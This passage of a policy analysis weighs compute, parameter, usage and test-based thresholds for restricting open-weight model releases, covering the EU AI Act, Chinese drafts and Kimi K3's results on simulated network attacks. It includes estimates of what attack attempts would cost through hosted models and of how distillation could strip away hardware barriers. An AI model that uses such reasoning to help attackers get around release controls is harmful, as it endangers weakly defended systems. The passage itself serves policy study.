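The proposals use or imply four measures for drawing the line: the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, the number of users, and the model's performance in tests.

Training compute has one great advantage for a rule about publication. The developer can estimate it before training begins, from the size of the model and the amount of text it plans to use. The usual estimate for a language model is:

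training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter: about two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

The word "active" matters because many large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the model's many blocks process each token. A model can therefore have trillions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token.

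Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Both inputs are illustrative assumptions, not figures from Moonshot. The model would fall just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about eleven times below the 10²⁶ in the Chinese export draft. The formula uses only active parameters, so the estimate would be the same if the model had 2.8 trillion parameters in total. If all 2.8 trillion were active, training on the same number of tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cross both thresholds.

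Small changes in the assumptions also change the result. A little over 33 trillion training tokens would put the model above the European threshold. The "A95B" in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B apparently means 95 billion active parameters. With the same 30 trillion tokens, the estimate for that model is 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and far below the Chinese one. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, so a developer near a threshold would have to add that computation.

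ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026, so China's compute threshold would have restricted none of them. The largest used roughly 2 × 10²⁵, according to the research group Epoch AI. The threshold matches those in the 2023 American executive order and a Californian law, and the ministry says it consulted international practice. American laboratories have far more chips, so a threshold that captures the largest American training runs may be too high to capture any Chinese ones.

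Compute can also be a misleading measure because a laboratory can train its model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and so gain abilities that were developed with someone else's compute. How much it gains varies by subject, and The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain why K3 trails American models so clearly at turning flaws into attacks.

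Parameter count is easier to check, since anyone can count the parameters in the published file. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better guide to the Chinese frontier than compute, because laboratories short of chips prefer mixture-of-experts designs. But developers choose the size of their models, so a company could avoid the export rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

The measure can also miss capable models. By ChinaTalk's count, only four Chinese models since mid-2024 have exceeded two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. None is from Zhipu or DeepSeek, so Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until K3 appeared, would have fallen below the line. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a European proposal for tiered release, found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on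 Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. It still treats size as a usable but imperfect proxy, which is surely right for differences that large. Size is much less useful for distinguishing a model with one trillion parameters from one with two trillion.

The number of users gives some indication of how far a fault would spread, but it has the weakness already noted in the Scholars' Draft: nobody can count the users of published weights, and there are none before release. The export draft's world ranking includes another measure of usage, the number of calls that software makes to a model, and ChinaTalk warns that this could bring in cheap, popular models that are far from the frontier.

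Tests measure the capabilities that regulators worry about, but they come late, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a task may succeed when a more skilled team gives it better tools. Someone must also choose a pass mark, even for a careful test. K3 would be over the line for hacking if the line were one complete attack on the simulated network, but below it if the line were success in half of all attempts or full control of the browser. UK AISI and CAISI recommend no threshold of this kind.

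A Chinese rule that held weights back until the first test results came in might not delay a release by much. Two governments published useful results from a small set of tests a week after K3's launch, before its weights were available. Moonshot had already chosen to leave eleven days between launching the model and uploading the weights.

A compute or size threshold is an easy way to determine which models need testing, and the test results could then determine which weights to withhold. The threshold would have to be low, and small models trained specifically for hacking or biology would need a separate trigger for testing. Otherwise the security company's adapter would go untested.

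### Open models above the European threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's annex that include parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. The EU combines all four measures but uses compute as the default.

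For models below the line, the Act exempts developers that publish weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and downstream companies. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 53 withdraws that relief above the line, so the developer of an open model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, although that protection has little effect once the weights are public.

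The Act doesn't require permission to publish weights. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order can't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The Act's voluntary code of practice partly reflects this difficulty. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, so the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

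If K3's training compute is near the 2 × 10²⁵ that ChinaTalk gives for the largest Chinese models, Moonshot has these duties in the EU, because the Act applies to foreign developers who place a model on the European market. On Zhu Yue's reading, Moonshot did not have to make a filing in China for the upload. A Chinese developer of a large open model could therefore face stricter obligations in the EU than in China.

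The EU also has a rule of thumb for derivatives, which the Chinese proposals lack. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original's training compute. For the model in the worked example, that would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most fine-tuning takes, and the security company would almost certainly stay below it. This approach spares students and small firms a permit like the one the CASS model law could require of them. However, short, low-compute fine-tuning on software flaws would also bring no new duties under these rules, however dangerous the result.

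### Who can run the largest models

A senior Zhipu engineer told Jamestown that a rule for the largest models may be unnecessary because hardly anybody can run them. The engineer added that the United States, the only actor with enough computing power to threaten China's national security, already has stronger models. By this reasoning, the United States would not need K3 if it were published, and others could not use it.

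Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and that the threat also depends on who is using them. When Anthropic's Mythos found old flaws in widely used software, a team of security experts was working with it, using the company's computing power. Webster asks whether any group has the skills, computing power and motive to attack China but is held back by having only today's open models and other existing techniques, and answers "maybe and maybe not".

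The argument is weakest on cost. An attacker doesn't have to buy the hardware, because outside companies host open models and sell access by the token. UK AISI and CAISI limited each attack on the simulated network to 100 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, each attempt would cost at most $300. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which would cost at most $3,000 in total. A responsible host could notice the attack and close the account, but because the model is published, the attacker can look for a less careful host.

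Hardware gets cheaper over time, and published weights cannot be withdrawn, so many more organisations may be able to run a model in 2030 that only a few hundred can run in 2026. Defences will also have improved by then, which may make the model less useful for attacks. But hospitals and small firms often run old software, and K3's demonstrated ability is against weakly defended systems.

The engineer's point about the United States applies only if the Commerce Ministry's aim is to deny a rival state an advantage, in which case there is little reason to withhold a model weaker than the rival's own. The models the United States has don't matter if the aim is to stop criminals. Hackers already use existing models, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek's, and Ding and Anderson write that open-weight systems attract hackers because they can run the models locally and change the settings.

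The hardware objection justifies some restraint. Fewer people have the hardware to misuse a model with trillions of parameters than a small one with the same abilities, so a regulator could reasonably accept somewhat more risk from the large one. It would then have to examine smaller derivatives especially carefully, because distilling K3's hacking ability into a model that fits on one machine would remove that hardware barrier.

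### If other countries publish equal models

One objection to Huang's ban is that it would bind only developers in China, and this applies to every Chinese limit on publication. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem among companies. Because there is no common standard for open release, one developer can publish a model after minimal evaluation that another would consider too dangerous to release.

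The objection would be strong if several countries were publishing models at the same level, but in 2026 they were not. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, K3 overtook it in July, and both are Chinese. Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. UK AISI and CAISI had seen four closed models complete the simulated attack before K3 did, but the owners of those models could refuse a request or cut off a customer. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, an attacker who wanted to run a model that strong on their own machines would have had no obvious substitute.

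The advantage might last only months, since other developers would catch up. That could still be long enough for software companies to find and fix many flaws, particularly if the laboratory used the time to warn them, as Zhipu did before it published GLM-5.3. A delay would help less against biological weapons, where there is no equivalent of a quick software update, so the case for limits shared by several countries is stronger there.

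A rule could also account for the objection in its threshold by allowing publication whenever an equally capable model is already freely available. DeepSeek's levels partly do this, as does the Concordia AI and Z.AI yardstick, which also compares against closed models. But if every laboratory may match the strongest open model, then once one laboratory publishes a dangerous model, all the others may publish equally dangerous ones. A regulator could limit the exception to models whose specific dangerous abilities have been tested and found to be no greater than those of the existing model.

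The Commerce Ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. In the same answers, it promises easier technology exports for capacity building and technology sharing within the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Jamestown says has 29 founding members. Easier exports to so many countries may suit a policy of winning influence abroad, but they would make it harder to persuade other governments to withhold their strongest model weights.
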